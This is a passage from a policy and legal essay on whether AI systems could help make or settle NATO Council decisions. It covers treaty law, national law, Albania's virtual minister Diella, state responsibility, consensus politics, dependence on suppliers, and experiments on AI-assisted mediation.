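NATO's Alliance Digital Strategy, from January 2026, comes closer to the Council's work. It calls for data to become part of "both political and military decision-making processes" and for faster, wider use of AI in NATO's digital services. It measures progress partly by how much AI and "automated assisted decision-making systems" make operations more effective. NATO's own bodies must try to follow the strategy. For member states it is mostly advice, but it becomes mandatory for any country that joins certain shared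 networks, including those that Allies set up for strategic political and military consultation. The strategy repeats the commitment to responsible use but does not specify which political decisions people must make themselves.

At their summit in July 2026, the Allies' leaders said in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They did not specify which models they meant or who would use them, but the pairing with a warfighting cloud suggests mainly military purposes. The leaders issued the declaration while meeting as the Council, so the Council itself has endorsed the adoption of powerful AI, though this falls far short of agreeing to let AI take part in its decisions.

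The Romanian newspaper Cotidianul reported that Secretary General Rutte, in a speech on 23 November 2026, stressed the need to keep human control over decisions made with the help of AI. It paraphrased him in one sentence and did not quote him, so he may have meant weapons, military planning, political decisions or all of them. Rutte addressed the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a gathering of legislators from the member countries, in Berlin that day, and NATO published the transcript as *Address* (2026). *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech*, in The Brussels Times, covers his remarks on defence spending, industrial production, Ukraine and the resilience of societies, but does not mention AI. Cotidianul's paraphrase fits NATO's published principles, but it is weak evidence of a policy on the Council.

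### Does the main criticism apply to PM-ADM?

Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington raise three objections in *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a response to a promotional video that NATO released in 2024 about AI and decision-making in modern war. They did not examine PM-ADM, but each objection bears on it to some extent.

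They argue that NATO's systems still have difficulty exchanging data, so AI could work from old or irrelevant information. Allied Command Transformation had already conceded much of this in its request for information, where it wrote that connecting NATO's separate command systems took great effort and cost. At least partly for that reason, it made data collection the first phase of PM-ADM.

The technical side of the problem may have become easier since then. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the command, told reporters in November 2026 that AI now lets different weapons systems communicate even without a common standard. He called this extraordinary news for NATO, according to Boursorama's *L'IA, qui bouleverse déjà la façon de faire la guerre*. He said confidentiality was the bigger problem in using commercial cloud services, but that AI could help by selecting what an Ally needs to see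 and masking the rest.

Confidentiality is probably the harder part for the Council. A government may suspect a particular state of cutting a cable because of intelligence that it will not share with the 31 other members. PM-ADM would then lack the evidence that matters most to that government's position. It could use open sources instead, but every government can already read those.

The second objection is that AI does not necessarily make a situation clearer, and can produce plausible but false information. PM-ADM's formal rules offer some protection because analysts can trace a conclusion to its sources, and the command also plans standards for the accuracy and consistency of data. But the ten main performance requirements in the request cover current data, tailored displays, pattern recognition and analysis of options, and under none of them must the system show how uncertain its predictions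 are. An ambassador who sees a clear map of likely outcomes could reasonably think the forecast is more certain than it is. The objection therefore applies quite strongly to the published design, although the command could fix this by adding a requirement.

Reynolds and Atalan also think that NATO's principles for responsible AI need much more detail, and they point out that NATO has no means of enforcing AI standards on its members. The templates and test centres in the 2024 strategy are meant to supply some of the detail. NATO would control PM-ADM as a shared system and could set conditions for its use, so the lack of enforcement matters more for software inside national ministries, such as a program that selects which texts an official sees before a silence deadline.

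Those ministries also differ in what they can do with AI. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes uneven adoption of military AI across the European Allies and American dominance of both the AI industry and the military use of AI. PM-ADM could give a small delegation analysis that it could not produce at home, but the delegation would struggle to check it. A larger Ally could compare the analysis with its own systems' output and argue for changes before the options reached the Council.

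## Does the law require people to decide?

Since NATO's AI principles do not reserve the Council's decisions for people, any legal rule that does so must come from older texts, whose authors did not have software in mind. A lawyer looking for it there could argue as follows:

1. The Council consists of states.
2. States act through representatives whom they have authorised.
3. Those representatives are persons.
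4. Therefore a machine cannot make the Council's decisions.

This argument is strong against letting a machine represent a state in meetings, but much weaker against letting foreign ministry software decide what a human representative will say. International law has rules about who can represent a state, but it leaves the way a government reaches its position almost entirely to national law.

### The members are states

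Under Article 9 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, the parties set up a Council "on which each of them shall be represented". The parties are states, and under Article 10 they can invite only another European state to join. An AI system is not a state, so it could not have its own seat and veto alongside the 32 Allies unless they changed the treaty.

The treaty also leaves some judgements to each Ally. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one Ally counts as an attack on all, and each must take "such action as it deems necessary". Michel writes in the FOI memo that the United States insisted on this qualified wording because Congress feared that a multilateral body would take over its power to declare war. So even if a machine made the Council's decisions, it could not use Article 5 to commit any Ally's forces.

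The word "deems" and the similar phrase in Article 4, "in the opinion of any of them", do not necessarily require human thought, though a lawyer might read them that way. A state has no mind of its own, so in law its opinion is the opinion of whoever acts for it, and the treaty has no rule about who or what that must be.

The consensus rule and the silence procedure are customs, and the treaty does not mention the NPG. The argument's only written basis is therefore that the members are states and that each has a representative.

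### The representatives are persons

The Ottawa Agreement of 1951, which gives NATO, its staff and the national delegations their legal status, comes closer to describing a representative. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement on the Status of the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (1955) reproduces the text, and the article on ambassadors begins "Every person designated by a Member State". The equally authoritative French version uses "personne".

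The Agreement's other articles on representatives make sense only for human beings, even though a company can be a person in law and the Agreement gives NATO itself legal personality. Representatives from the capitals are immune from arrest, can bring in their furniture duty-free and, like their spouses, are exempt from immigration restrictions.

However, these articles cover a representative's privileges, not whom a government may choose. If an Ally designated a software system as its ambassador, the system would probably gain no immunities, and Belgium, as the host country, would owe it no diplomatic treatment, but no clause makes the designation void. The Agreement is good evidence that the Allies assumed their representatives would be people, but weaker evidence that they legally required this.

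The rules for treaties are stricter. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines "full powers" as a document in which a state's competent authority designates a person or persons to represent it, for example to sign a treaty. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need this document. An ambassador accredited to an international organisation can adopt the text of a treaty there without full powers, but may need them to sign it. If someone without authority performs one of these acts, it has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. A program's "signature" on a treaty would therefore have no legal effect until someone competent confirmed it. The United States and France have not joined the convention, but governments generally accept these rules as customary law.

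Few of the Council's decisions are treaties, however. The protocols on Finland's and Sweden's accession were treaties, so the Allies' ambassadors signed them in July 2022 and each Ally then had to ratify them. Türkiye and Hungary did not ratify Sweden's protocol until early 2024, according to the FOI memo.

The cable policy, by contrast, would be a political decision that needs no signature, full powers or ratification. NATO's customs alone determine how an Ally agrees to it, and under the silence procedure an Ally agrees by doing nothing. This makes it hard to argue that consent requires an act only a person can perform.

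### What national law adds

Under Article 11, the Allies must carry out the treaty's provisions "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes", so national law also applies. The best-known of these processes concern sending troops abroad. According to Michel, German law requires a simple majority in parliament for deployments outside NATO territory that do not fall under Article 5, and Hungarian law requires two-thirds. The Hungarian requirement may not cover missions that NATO has decided on. In the United States, Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, although presidents have often used force without a declaration.

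Such rules require a human vote before soldiers can carry out the Council's decision. If software had settled Germany's position on a distant mission, the German parliament could still refuse to send soldiers. But it could not undo Germany's consent in the Council, and the operation could go ahead with other countries' forces, as the Kosovo campaign did when Greece took no part in the combat missions. Parliaments also do not vote on most NATO decisions, such as a policy on cables.

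The European Union's AI Act would add little protection. Kulueva, in a policy brief for the European Student Think Tank, criticises the Act for excluding systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A program that a foreign ministry used only for NATO's defence business would probably be exempt. If the ministry also used it for civilian work, that use could come under the Act, which requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The Act does not apply to the governments of Allies outside the European Union, such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Türkiye, when they run their own systems at home.

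### Could a government let software settle its position?

The answer would depend on the country and on how much of the decision the government left to the AI. If a foreign minister approves the range of wordings that an AI agent may accept in a negotiation, the agent applies the minister's decision, much as a junior diplomat applies standing instructions. Many legal systems would probably allow this if the minister had authority over the matter and could withdraw the approval.

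Letting a program form positions without such limits is harder to defend. Constitutions give powers to particular officeholders and hold them responsible for how they use those powers. Albania's constitution, for example, has each minister direct the work within their powers "under his responsibility". A minister who let a program make the whole choice would arguably no longer be exercising the power, and a court could find the arrangement unlawful.

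Someone would first have to bring a case. Courts often give governments wide freedom in foreign policy, and the instructions sent to a NATO delegation are usually secret. If the software had let a silence deadline pass without objecting, there might not even be an instruction to challenge.

Winning such a case at home would not necessarily free the Ally from what it had agreed in Brussels. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot normally escape a treaty by arguing that it broke its own rules about who could consent, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was of fundamental importance. The other Allies could apply the same reasoning to a Council decision. They would have heard an ambassador agree, or seen a deadline pass without an objection, and would have had no reason to ask who or what had decided the Ally's position.

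### Albania's AI minister

Albania, which joined NATO in 2009, has come closest to giving software a government office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, e-Albania, would join his cabinet as a minister and oversee public procurement. If a government could validly appoint software as a minister, it could presumably make it defence minister and send it to the NPG.

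The announcement went further than the legal documents. The presidential decree that appointed Rama also made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reported the president's office as saying that the decree appointed only the prime minister and gave him "a specific function", and that he was the one who met the constitution's conditions. Diella was not among the 16 cabinet members the president approved, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

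Rama followed the same legal form in parliament. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he let Diella's avatar address the members during his own speaking time, on the grounds that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities.

The avatar's speech addressed critics who considered the appointment unconstitutional. It said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). This reply is weak because, although Albania's constitution may not ban software, it does require ministers to be eligible for parliament. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* notes that ministers must also be citizens. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert whom DW interviewed, argued that the constitutional meaning of "minister" cannot be separated from a physical person who is accountable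 to citizens.

Diella does not seem to have used any ministerial power either. In February 2026, Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described it as still technically a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Albania's procurement agency had said the project was still in development. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* still calls Diella the virtual minister in a report on a video message about a new model of centralised procurement.

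No court seems to have decided whether Diella's post is constitutional or who is legally responsible for Diella. The opposition announced in September 2025 that it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court, as Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported. A year later, according to ABC Color, the opposition had taken the question of legal responsibility to that court.

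In a narrower case before the Administrative Court in Tirana, Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella's avatar, says she agreed to their use only for the website's assistant. The court refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The case concerns her personal data, so she could win it without affecting whether software may hold office.

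Diella is therefore weak evidence that an Ally can legally appoint a machine, because a person kept the office and the software received only a title. A government could avoid the legal question the same way at NATO, by keeping a human ambassador in the seat while a system produces every position. It is also unclear whether Rama's responsibility for Diella's "functioning" would make him liable for a particular contract if the system ever awarded one. ABC Color reported that no named person was legally responsible for Diella.

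### Who would be responsible?

If software settled an Ally's position, the Ally would be responsible for it under international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for what its ministries and embassies do, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for omissions, which could include failing to break silence. Since a ministry's program is a tool of the ministry, the government could not avoid responsibility by showing that no official had chosen the result.

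A state bears this kind of responsibility only when it breaks an international obligation, and agreeing to a foolish cable policy does not break one. But suppose the Council approved the rule under which a monitoring system sends warships to damaged cables, and one of them unlawfully boarded a merchant vessel on the high seas. The country where the vessel was registered could hold the warship's country responsible, unless the boarding counted as NATO's act alone.

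That would depend on who controlled the warship. In separate 2011 articles on international organisations, the Commission proposed that an organisation is responsible for what forces placed at its disposal by a state do if it has effective control over their conduct. In a NATO operation, the alliance's commanders direct the ships, but each country keeps ultimate command of its own and can withdraw them. A state and an organisation can both be responsible for the same act, as they might be in this example.

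It would be harder to hold the other governments responsible. Under the Commission's articles, a country can be responsible if it knowingly helps the organisation to act unlawfully, or uses the organisation to avoid one of its own obligations, but not merely because it is a member or took part in a decision according to the organisation's rules.

The knowledge requirement could give governments a reason to leave decisions to software. If a ministry's sorting program let the rule on ships pass, the ministry could claim that nobody there knew what the rule contained. It could not claim this if an official had read and accepted the text. A court might reject the claim on the grounds that a government cannot choose not to look and then plead ignorance, but this seems untested.

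Courts have had few chances to settle such questions. Neither set of articles is a treaty, and states have been slower to accept the one on organisations. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries at the International Court of Justice over the 1999 bombing. The court dismissed all ten cases without deciding whether the campaign was the act of those countries, of NATO or of both. NATO could not have been sued there because only states can be parties. The Ottawa Agreement gives it immunity in national courts unless it waives that immunity.

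### What the Allies could change

One objection to the whole legal argument is that the Allies made most of these rules and could change them. How hard that would be depends on where each rule comes from.

| Rule | Source | How it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Only states are members | North Atlantic Treaty, Articles 9 and 10 | All the Allies amend the treaty and ratify the change |
| A decision stands if no Ally objects | Custom | The Allies agree on a different practice |
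| An ambassador is a person | Ottawa Agreement, Article 12 | The Council makes a supplementary agreement with the countries concerned |
| Parliament approves certain deployments | National law | Each country changes its own law |
| Force is lawful only in limited cases | UN Charter | The Allies cannot change it within NATO |
| States answer to outsiders for unlawful acts | General international law | The Allies cannot change it within NATO |

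Customs are the easiest to adapt. In the 2003 dispute over Türkiye, the Allies bypassed the deadlock without amending a treaty. They moved the Turkish request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat, and the committee quickly reached a consensus.

Some written rules have proved almost as flexible. In April 1952 the Allies' deputies, acting for their governments, agreed a short minute that gave the Secretary General certain legal functions under the Ottawa Agreement. The minute also lets the Council transfer those functions to "such other person" as it chooses, so the deputies, too, took for granted that a person would hold them.

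The North Atlantic Treaty has no article on amendment, but its members can amend it by agreement, and they have done so. In 1951 the protocol on the accession of Greece and Türkiye redefined the territory that Article 5 covers. In 1963, after Algeria became independent, the Council simply noted that the clauses on the former French departments there no longer applied. Giving an AI system a seat would change the treaty far more than either step did, and would surely need a formal amendment.

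National law would often have to change as well. For example, Canada's *Privileges and Immunities (North Atlantic Treaty Organisation) Act* (1985) refers to the Ottawa Agreement, so the Canadian parliament might have to legislate before a new kind of representative could have legal status there.

A single government could block any change that needs everyone's agreement. When some US senators proposed abolishing the consensus rule in 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell replied that no member, including the United States, would let NATO make decisions on defence commitments without its agreement. The same concern would probably arise if Allies proposed to be bound by an AI system's decisions.

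The Allies cannot change some other rules, even if all 32 governments agree. Under Article 7, the treaty does not affect their obligations under the UN Charter, which allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Allies must also report to the Security Council any measures they take under Article 5. The law of armed conflict still binds them, and further treaties and national pledges cover nuclear weapons.

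These outside rules do not expressly require a person to make the Council's political decisions, but they apply to those decisions however the Allies reach them. The Allies could agree among themselves to treat a system's output as a Council decision, but they could not bind the owner of the merchant vessel, or the country whose flag it flew, to that agreement.

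## Could consensus among governments include a machine?

All 32 governments could agree to treat a system's output as a Council decision, but they would need a reason to do so. Specialists discussed the idea in November 2020 at an online conference on how data and AI might change the alliance's decisions, and they did not expect it to happen soon. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the University of Bologna and the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a think tank in Rome, organised the conference. *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro, 2021) contains its papers and reports on the discussions.

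In the report that deals with the Council, Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defence College recorded the view that AI was unlikely to make decisions for the Council or the NPG "any time soon", for psychological, cultural, organisational, political and technical reasons. He explained few of them. He wrote that people hesitate to give up control, and that machine learning needs plenty of data. Political decisions, he added, often depend on judgement, which is hard to turn into data and which machines could not "yet" master.

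The conference took place two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A language model can now draft a plausible compromise from a few paragraphs about what each side wants, so the technical reason is weaker. The cultural and political reasons could apply no matter how good the software becomes, but Gilli did not develop either.

### What governments produce when they agree

Michel's FOI memo suggests how the cultural argument would go, although he was not writing about AI. He treats consensus as part of NATO's culture, not just a mechanical procedure. Because any Ally can block a proposal, no government can take another for granted, and each has to build support for its ideas. Diplomats who do this for years learn what their partners care about and how far each will move. Sometimes a government lets a text pass because a partner badly needs it.

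On this view, the Council mainly produces commitments. When a text passes, 32 governments have said, or allowed the others to conclude, that they will stand by it. Even if an AI system worked out the best possible policy on undersea cables, and every expert agreed that it was the best, no government would have promised to pay for the patrols or to support the Ally whose cable had failed. Predicting what the governments would accept wouldn't commit them either, because they would still have to agree.

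If this is right, a machine cannot replace the governments' consent, however accurate it is, but the argument places far fewer limits on who or what may write the text they consent to. Two of NATO's hardest disputes help to show the difference between writing a text and consenting to it.

### Kosovo, 1999

Before NATO bombed Yugoslavia, some Allies stressed the humanitarian case for intervening, while others worried that the alliance would appear to be attacking a sovereign state. They first sought a UN Security Council resolution, but never submitted one because Russia signalled that it would veto it. According to Gallis, the Allies then debated in the Council whether to go to war without a resolution, and decided that the consent of all 19 governments then in NATO gave the campaign some political legitimacy. They put off military action for several days while civilians were dying in Kosovo.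 Officials who took part said that the need for consensus outweighed the need to act quickly.

The consent was valuable because it came from 19 governments, whose agreement at least partly answered the complaint that NATO had no authority to attack. A system might have correctly forecast that bombing would make Yugoslav forces withdraw, and the Allies would have wanted to know that, but the forecast would not have resolved the question of authority.

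Greece joined the consensus only by staying silent, against the wishes of nearly all its public. Its government probably weighed its objections against the consequences of blocking 18 allies, rather than deciding that the war was right. A program that predicted Greece's position from polls and ministers' speeches might well have predicted an objection. A correct prediction would have required information about how much the government minded being alone, which the ministers themselves may not have known until they had to choose.

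The Greek case also counts against the cultural argument, because Greece's silence completed the consensus. If silence is enough, a government that let a machine's proposal pass without objecting would be just as committed. Bargaining and trust may explain why governments are willing to stay silent, but NATO's procedure includes no check on whether any bargaining took place.

Governments also let others make some choices during the campaign. Before the bombing began, the Allies divided possible targets into three phases. Gallis explains that the Council had to consent only to moving from one phase to the next, although newspapers reported that every Ally had to approve every target. The first phase covered clearly military targets such as air defences and airfields. The second included bridges and petroleum depots, which civilians also used. The third included police headquarters involved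 in ethnic cleansing, which were often in the middle of cities.

The ambassadors therefore accepted a general description of what NATO would hit and left others to choose the individual targets. Member governments still interfered. Gallis, drawing partly on the memoir of Wesley Clark, then SACEUR, writes that the Pentagon, the White House and the British government did most to delay attacks on targets in the later phases. Governments would probably put the same pressure on a system that selected targets or responses within limits set by the Council, and NATO would have to decide whose instructions the system should follow.

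### Türkiye, 2003

In February 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan defensive systems for Türkiye in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war, and to replace some American forces in the Balkans. France, Germany and Belgium objected by breaking silence. Türkiye then asked for consultations about its defence under Article 4, and the United States proposed taking the request to the Defence Planning Committee, which did not include France. Germany was willing to help Türkiye on those terms and dropped its opposition. Belgium, now isolated, did the same, and NATO sent surveillance aircraft and Patriot air-defence missiles.

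The threat from Iraq probably changed very little during those days, but agreeing came to mean something different. Agreeing to a request from Washington could look like support for the war, while agreeing to an ally's request for help under the treaty looked more like ordinary solidarity. The Belgian government also faced a different choice once it stood alone. An analysis of the military problem would not capture either change.

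A language model that knew NATO's committees could quite possibly have proposed this route, since mediators often suggest separating one request from another. Carrying it out was harder, because it meant leaving France out of the decision. Gallis reports that the manoeuvre raised the question of whether the United States and others were trying to avoid or weaken consensus, and the Secretary General admitted to damage, though only "above, not below the waterline". A government that loses out in this way at least knows whom to blame and can ask for something in return later. If a system had recommended the route, French diplomats would surely have asked who built it and what goals its builders had given it.

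### Answering to parliaments and voters

A minister who agrees to a military operation has to defend it at home. If soldiers die, members of parliament will ask why the government consented, and a minister who replied that an AI system had made the decision would be admitting to not having done the job. Politicians therefore have a strong personal reason to make these decisions themselves.

Erskine and Miller (2026) fear that political leaders will be tempted to pass responsibility to machines. Their paper, *Computer says, “war”*, introduces a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war. Language models imitate deliberation so well that people may take their output for considered judgement and then treat the system as something that can bear responsibility. Leaders could use this to escape blame. Erskine and Miller consider the temptation a more serious danger than an AI that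 escapes human control.

The two incentives probably lead to the same arrangement, in which ministers keep the formal authority and use a system's advice to deflect blame when they need to. Ministers who only followed a recommendation could blame the system if the operation went badly. They could also take credit for a success or change course after a public outcry, which would be harder if they had handed over the decision. Governments can already use the alliance in this way. In 1999, for example, Greek ministers could tell voters that their allies had been determined to act.

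NATO Deputy Secretary General Radmila Shekerinska told companies in November 2026 that human oversight of AI should remain in place "at all times", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO urges defence tech firms to act as 'partners' in global security*. She made the remark after describing how AI can find vulnerabilities and detect threats, so she may not have had political decisions in mind. Oversight also doesn't require a person to make each decision. An official can oversee software that lets silence deadlines pass without choosing which proposals it lets through.

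The political argument is strongest on sovereignty, which concerns what other governments can make a government do. Michel writes in the FOI memo that the consensus rule protects every government from having to go along with a decision it opposes, and that this matters most when NATO uses force. Governments keep some control even after they have agreed. In Afghanistan, several joined the NATO mission but imposed restrictions, known as caveats, on where and how commanders could use their troops. Some military leaders complained that their own soldiers were bearing too much of the risk. NATO's commanders pressed for change in public and in private, and the restrictions became less common.

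A system whose output bound every Ally would remove this control. Governments would be giving software a power that they have never given one another, because no Ally can outvote another in the Council. This objection would hold even if the system were fair, accurate and popular. If each government could still refuse the output, the system would only be writing proposals, as the International Staff does now. The objection does not apply to a single government using software to settle its own position, since that would not bind the others without their consent.

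### Whose model, whose data and whose cloud?

Even if allies kept the final decision, they would want to know where a system's advice came from. A cable recommendation might depend on a model built by an American company, intelligence from a handful of countries, and computers in a commercial data centre. Each of these could give someone a way to influence the result.

Participants at the 2020 conference had noticed part of the problem. Gilli reported in the volume by Lucarelli and colleagues that Allies had different views and policies on data, including privacy, sharing and sovereignty. They also wanted different things from AI. Some might use it only to make logistics more efficient, others for intelligence in the field, and others as a much larger part of their armed forces. He concluded that defence was a sovereign matter in which national governments, not NATO, made most decisions.

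Six years later, NATO's technology leaders described trust as the main obstacle. Admiral Vandier of Allied Command Transformation told NATO Edge, a conference in Izmir, in November 2026 that trust was "the most important thing", including trust in AI agents and decision-making tools. Major General Rainer Beeck, one of NATO's senior cyberspace commanders, said that the alliance had to choose how to classify each kind of data. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, who leads NATO's cyber and digital transformation, thought that the bottleneck was often permission, meaning classification, national rules and decisions about trust. The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry* reported all three comments.

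Vandier was more specific in Brussels on 25 November. According to Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament*, he told reporters that NATO already had the technology but could not share classified data on a large scale. He and his colleagues were speaking mainly about military systems, but they all want NATO to adopt AI faster, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

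His proposal to let AI mask sensitive details would help a commander who wants the position of a suspicious ship more than it would help an ambassador. A government deciding whether to accuse a foreign state of cutting a cable will want to know how its ally found out, and the masking may remove that information. The masking software must also have access to the secrets it hides, so allies would have to trust whoever runs it.

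Many Allies would have to trust an American company. Palantir, a US data-analysis firm, makes the Maven system that NATO's commanders use. NATO bought it in March 2025, only six months after setting out its requirements. Vandier told Politico in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, Palantir had no competition, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*. That same month, German intelligence had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, over Palantir. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO’s digital arsenal*, written after the Ankara summit, accepts that the alliance needs shared standards but warns that basing them on American software would make Allies dependent on it.

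France has gone further and made military AI a matter of national sovereignty. Erkul Dayanç (2026) reported in *France designates military AI as 'essential security interest'* that France gave the technology that status in June 2026, and that its defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, put it on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The policy covers AI in systems that can use or suppress force, so it would not obviously apply to software that advises ambassadors. But a government that insists on controlling the AI in its weapons would probably not let AI it doesn't control decide whether to use them.

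But NATO's purchase of Maven also suggests that distrust may slow the adoption of a useful tool without stopping it. European Allies had the same worries about American technology in 2025, and NATO bought the system anyway because it was available and the United States already used it.

Technical arrangements could reduce some of the distrust. Vandier defines digital sovereignty as owning and controlling one's data and deciding whom to share it with, which is much easier to achieve than making every chip and program at home. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice* describes an intelligence cloud in which Allies would share the processing while each kept ownership of its data. Allies could also run a model on NATO's own computers and test it before each update. These measures protect data and guard against interference, but they would not settle what the model should aim for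 when Allies want different things.

### Who slowed Starshield?

The risk of depending on a supplier became clear in the autumn of 2026. Ukraine's forces rely on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In mid-October, Ukrainian officials complained that new limits on the service, imposed without warning or explanation, had slowed the drones that shoot down Russian attack drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 24 October that speeds had returned to normal, but by mid-November he was reporting restrictions again, according to News' *US senators demand restoration of Ukraines Starshield capabilities* (2026).

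Nobody could say with certainty who was responsible. Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard as *Democratic US senators order Musk to preserve records on Ukraine Starlink access*, said it had learned in October that the order came from inside the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that such decisions were up to SpaceX and Musk. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit came from the American military and ultimately the president. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the restriction himself. 444's *Elzárhatják a demokraták a SpaceX pénzcsapját* (2026) gives both Musk's account and the Journal's. It also reports that Jim Himes, who was due to lead the US House intelligence committee from January, had asked Musk and the director of national intelligence for an explanation. Himes wrote that the committee could not authorise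 money for government systems that the government did not fully control.

The comparison is useful, even though Starshield is a communications service rather than an AI adviser and Ukraine is not a member of NATO. Even members of the US Congress had to ask who controlled a system their government relies on, and smaller Allies would have less chance of finding out. They would also find it harder to notice interference with an AI model than with a satellite link. Soldiers can tell when a connection slows down, but a change that made a model recommend patrols a little less often might go unnoticed.

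A supplier can also change its terms. Erskine and Miller recount how OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models in January 2024, and how Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes made military use easier, but such policies can be reversed within a few years, and a company could later restrict military use.

### What experiments on mediation have found

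The best evidence against the cultural argument comes from experiments in which AI helped people to agree. A well-known early system is the Habermas Machine of 2024, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist of how people reach understanding through discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). All are affiliated with Google DeepMind, and several helped to build the system, so they are not neutral judges of it.

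The researchers put people into small groups and gave them a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each person wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank these drafts, based on that person's opinion.
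4. The system combined the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election, and showed the group the top drafts.
5. People ranked what they saw, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received revised statements to rank.
6. They chose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, who needed several minutes for work that the system did in seconds. Groups were also less divided afterwards. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that the simulated election contributed most to its success. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more than its share.

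At first glance, this is quite close to what the International Staff does with the cable policy. Officials collect positions, guess what each delegation will accept, circulate a draft and revise it after criticism. A system that did this better and in seconds could save months.

More recently, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared disputes that had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion, and it suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped people find solutions that left both sides better off, but that result was only marginally significant, so it could more easily be due to chance. The human mediators were novices, and a Secretary General who used to be a prime minister would be harder to outperform.

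*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most awkward result for anyone who wants to keep people in the process. In the study, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played three games, each with a different form of help from a language model. An "Advisor" suggested offers, a "Coach" commented on the player's own offers, and a "Delegate" made the moves itself. Players could always choose to act without the model's help.

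People liked the Advisor best (44 percent preferred it, against 19 percent for the Delegate), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate. All three games used the same model, and its offers created more joint value than people's own. With the Advisor and the Coach, players changed, overrode or ignored those offers, and so lost much of the benefit. When some players used the Delegate, others in their group who did not use it also gained, by 21.6 percent. The researchers suggest designs in which an AI acts unless a person vetoes the move in time, which is similar to NATO's silence procedure.

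Ambassadors may well "filter out" good compromises in the same way at times. But in the game, the researchers knew what every chip was worth to every player, so they could show that an override had cost the group money. No such figure exists for a cable policy. When an ambassador rejects a sensible text, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is caution or habit, or an interest that nobody had told the system about. A trade in the game also needed only two of the three players to agree, whereas the Council needs every member's agreement.

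### When the parties are states

The Habermas Machine depended on people writing down what they thought, which governments often can't do. A foreign ministry might be ready to accept a weaker text on cables but would lose its bargaining position if the others found out, so it would hesitate to tell a shared mediator. It might also have intelligence it cannot reveal. The system would then predict the reactions of 32 governments from stated positions that several of them had chosen to mislead the others.

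Diplomats would soon learn to exploit the Habermas Machine's rules. An earlier version could be set to consider only the most dissatisfied participant, which is close to how consensus works in the Council. Tessler and colleagues point out that methods of this kind, which compare how strongly people feel, are easier to manipulate by exaggerating. The later version reduces this problem by using rankings instead. But a text can win a ranked election even if one participant finds it intolerable, and at NATO one objection is enough to stop it.

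People in these studies could also change their minds, and the groups became less divided because their members moved towards one another within minutes. An ambassador who is persuaded by a new wording still needs the capital to agree, and ministers there may depend on a coalition partner or a parliamentary vote. A mediator that worked only with the 32 ambassadors would not reach the people who decide the hardest questions.

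Governments can sometimes agree on a text because it is vague. Gallis notes that they may argue over phrasing to make it vague enough that each can explain the decision to its own public in its own way. A language model could write vague sentences on request. Human drafters can leave their reasons for such wording unstated, but NATO's principles for AI call for traceability, and a record showing that the system chose a phrase because two governments understood it differently would be embarrassing if it leaked.

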